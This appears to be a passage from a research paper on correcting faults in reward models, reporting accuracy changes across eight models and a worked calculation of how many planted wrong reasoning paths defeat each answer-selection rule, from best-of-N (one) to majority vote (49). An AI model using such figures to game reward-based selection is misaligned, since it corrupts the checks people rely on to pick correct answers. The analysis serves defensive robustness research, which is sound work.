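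The correction raised the share of pairs in which the good answer won from 62% to 86%, averaged over the eight models, on the types of fault chosen for correction. The better of two fine-tuning methods reached 70%. On the other types of fault, the share rose only from 80% to 81%. On the mathematics part of RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, the correction helped five models, by up to 22 points, and hurt three, by up to 7.

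These results cover known faults in fixed pairs of answers. GPT-5-mini added a particular fault as instructed and did not search for text that would raise a given model's score. The misleading answers stayed the same after the correction, but an attacker could look for a different weakness. The tests also compared two answers at a time, so they don't show how much HARVE would improve best-of-N selection or a vote among reasoning paths.

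A calculation gives some idea of how the selection rules would cope with deliberate gaming. Suppose a dishonest participant supplies some of the 128 paths in a pool, and these planted paths all give the same wrong answer and score 1.0. Among the honest paths, 60% are correct and score 0.8, and the rest give scattered wrong answers and score 0.3.

| Rule | Planted paths needed to win |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 1 |
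| Best-of-Majority, $\alpha=0.015$ | 2 |
| Majority-of-the-Bests, $m=11$ | 8 |
| Soft best-of-N, $\lambda=7.6$ | 16, to win more than half the time |
| Hybrid majority reward vote | 22 |
| Weighted reward-frequency vote | 39 |
| Weighted vote, raw scores | 42 |
| Majority vote | 49 |

Best-of-Majority and Majority-of-the-Bests handle rare accidents well, but a few coordinated paths can defeat them. The hybrid majority reward vote works only while at least half of the paths are correct. On a harder question where fewer than half are, a single planted path is enough to defeat it, as in best-of-N.
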